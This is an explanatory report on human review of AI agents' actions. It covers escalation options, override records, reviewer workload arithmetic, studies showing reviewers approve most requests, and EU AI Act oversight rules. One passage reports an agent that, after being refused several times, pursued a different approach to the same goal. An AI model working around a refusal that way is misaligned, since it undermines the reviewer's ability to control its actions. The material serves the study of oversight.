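The entry on effects is there because people often approve commands without knowing what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

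Links to the originals protect the reviewer from a misleading summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to produce harmless-looking summaries because reviewers tend to trust automated output. Sending the reviewer everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, finds that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests showing people the important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used.

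### What the person may decide

Most approval requests offer a choice between yes and no. Tallam adds six operations, and the reviewer may answer an escalation with any of them.

| Reply | What it could mean for order 5230 |
|---|---|
| Pause | Stop until the bank answers the shop's query |
| Escalate | Pass the case to the finance director |
| Narrow | Let the agent continue the enquiry, but take away its power to send refunds |
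| Modify | Send a different amount |
| Defer | Send the refund only if the bank confirms the second charge by Monday noon; otherwise, decide again |
| Rollback | Undo an earlier step, such as an email that promised the customer £80 |

Tallam argues that these six cover every decision such a system needs, but concedes that the argument is not a formal proof. Nobody has yet tested the full architecture with a live agent.

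People should word refusals carefully because an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. If the refunds manager refuses to send £80 to a card, the manager should therefore say whether the agent may offer a voucher instead.

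### While the task waits

Under "Escalate", the agent's run stops and the system saves its state until a reply arrives. The definition sets no time limit, so a forgotten request could wait forever. Tallam's "Pause" allows a limit, but the run resumes when the time is up. A shop that used "Pause" to wait for a manager's approval could send money that nobody had approved.

Zabolotnii proposes a safer rule, under which the system holds the task in a safe state or stops it if no qualified reviewer replies in time, and never treats silence as approval. The contract names the reviewer's role, the deadline and a person responsible for the fallback. It also accounts for queue length, because a named reviewer with no time to review does not satisfy the requirement.

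Waiting can also make a task late, so the record should separate time spent waiting for a person from time the agent spent working. After the person replies, the system must check the payment service again, since a colleague may have paid the customer in the meantime. It must also confirm that the approval still applies to the current version of the contract.

### The decision as a record

A person's decision needs its own log entry, as detailed as the entry for a verifier's verdict. In the draft *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a reviewer who changes an agent's work before approving it creates an "override" record. For example, a manager might correct an agent's draft message telling a customer that her money will arrive tomorrow.

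| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | The agent's draft and its hash |
| Change | "Tomorrow" replaced with "within ten days" |
| Result | The full message as approved |
| Reviewer and time | Refunds manager; Friday 15:20:10 |
| Reason | Some banks take ten days to credit a card |
| Policy cited | Refund policy version 4 |
| Original intent kept | Yes |

The last field would be "no" if the manager had turned the message into a refusal. This field helps the shop decide what to fix. Many overrides that keep the original intent suggest the agent makes the right decisions but carries them out badly, whereas many that replace it suggest the decisions are wrong. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating every override as correct, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

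The protocol records an abstention, where a participant declines to decide, separately from an escalation, and both can be distinguished from a timeout or a crash. It also records simple approvals and refusals.

A signed approval proves who approved something, but not that they read it. Shahid and colleagues say that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves without reading. The shop could also record when the reviewer opened the case, which evidence they looked at and when they replied. These records wouldn't prove that the reviewer read the evidence, but an approval eight seconds after opening a complicated case would give an auditor good reason to look closer.

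### How much review people can do

Let *N* be the number of tasks a day, *e* the share that the system escalates, and *m* the minutes each review takes:

hours of review a day = *N* × *e* × *m* / 60

If a system runs 2,000 tasks a day and escalates 5% of them, reviewing the escalated cases at 12 minutes each takes 20 staff hours a day. At a 15% escalation rate, it takes 60. A team with only 20 hours available must then leave 200 cases a day unreviewed or cut each review to four minutes.

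Escalating more can therefore make the work less safe. The table assumes that 40 of the 2,000 tasks are bad and that shorter reviews catch fewer of them. The last three rows use made-up rates.

| | 5% escalated | 15% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for review | 100 | 300 |
| Minutes per case, with 20 hours available | 12 | 4 |
| Bad tasks among those cases | 30 | 36 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
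| Bad tasks caught | 24 | 18 |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern when it accounts for reviewers' fatigue: safety is highest when fewer than all cases are escalated. Choosing which cases to escalate is also difficult. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company where output grew faster than review. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. Among developers active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the baseline.

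| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra human review therefore consisted of approvals without comment, which give an auditor the least evidence.

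The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the share accepted did not fall sharply. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects don't lead to a reversal. The automated reviews may have made up for the lost human ones, but the study can't show whether they did.

AI may not be the main reason that changes go unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests at 224 organisations and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates for AI-written and other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review, although somebody may have read them without commenting.

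### How well people check agents' requests

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. A better way to test whether people review requests carefully is to insert one they ought to refuse.

Anthropic hired a research vendor to test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

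The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Even so, real workers would have to do several times better than the testers before their approvals offered much protection.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found more resistance among 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

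| How permission worked | Average number of requests | Out-of-task requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and the person decided on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Cutting the number of requests didn't make people more careful. People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved most of the out-of-task actions. All three groups reported feeling in control.

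The approval rates aren't perfectly comparable, because people in the last group saw only the requests their own rules sent to them. Yan also assigned some later recruits to that group without randomising. An 18-action session is too short to measure the fatigue Anthropic saw after 50 requests.

More effort from the reviewer doesn't guarantee a better check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' programming work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

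### Safeguard or signature

Supporters of human review argue that no other check covers everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, that most organisations cannot afford thorough testing, and that checking only the output misses errors. People therefore have to supervise agents while they work.

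The opposing view is that a signature often shifts blame without preventing harm. Suppose a manager has four minutes for each of 300 cases and approves a £900 refund to the wrong account. The manager is on record as the approver, but whoever set the workload is at least as responsible for the error. If reviewers catch only one dangerous request in seven, their approval gives the shop someone to blame but adds very little safety.

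The evidence supports both views, for different kinds of review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but people seem to pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a stream of small ones. The Singapore Consensus also cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often, so people can review less often without giving up review altogether.

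For a shop, the difference depends largely on working conditions. Reviewers need enough time for each case, so the escalation rate has to fit the available staff. They also need the authority to refuse. A refusal must stop the action, and a reviewer's pay or standing shouldn't depend on how many cases they approve.

The shop also has to measure how well its reviewers do by adding test cases to the queue. It could insert refunds to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order, and make sure the system never sends the money, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. Some test cases should be ones that reviewers ought to approve, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

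If reviewers catch 45 of 60 bad test cases in a month, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 84%. A drop in the rate late in the day is a reason to shorten shifts. If the rate is near Anthropic's 13.6%, the shop should stop counting the approvals as a control, rely on a better automated check, and send fewer cases to people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

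Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so each institution has to set those figures itself.
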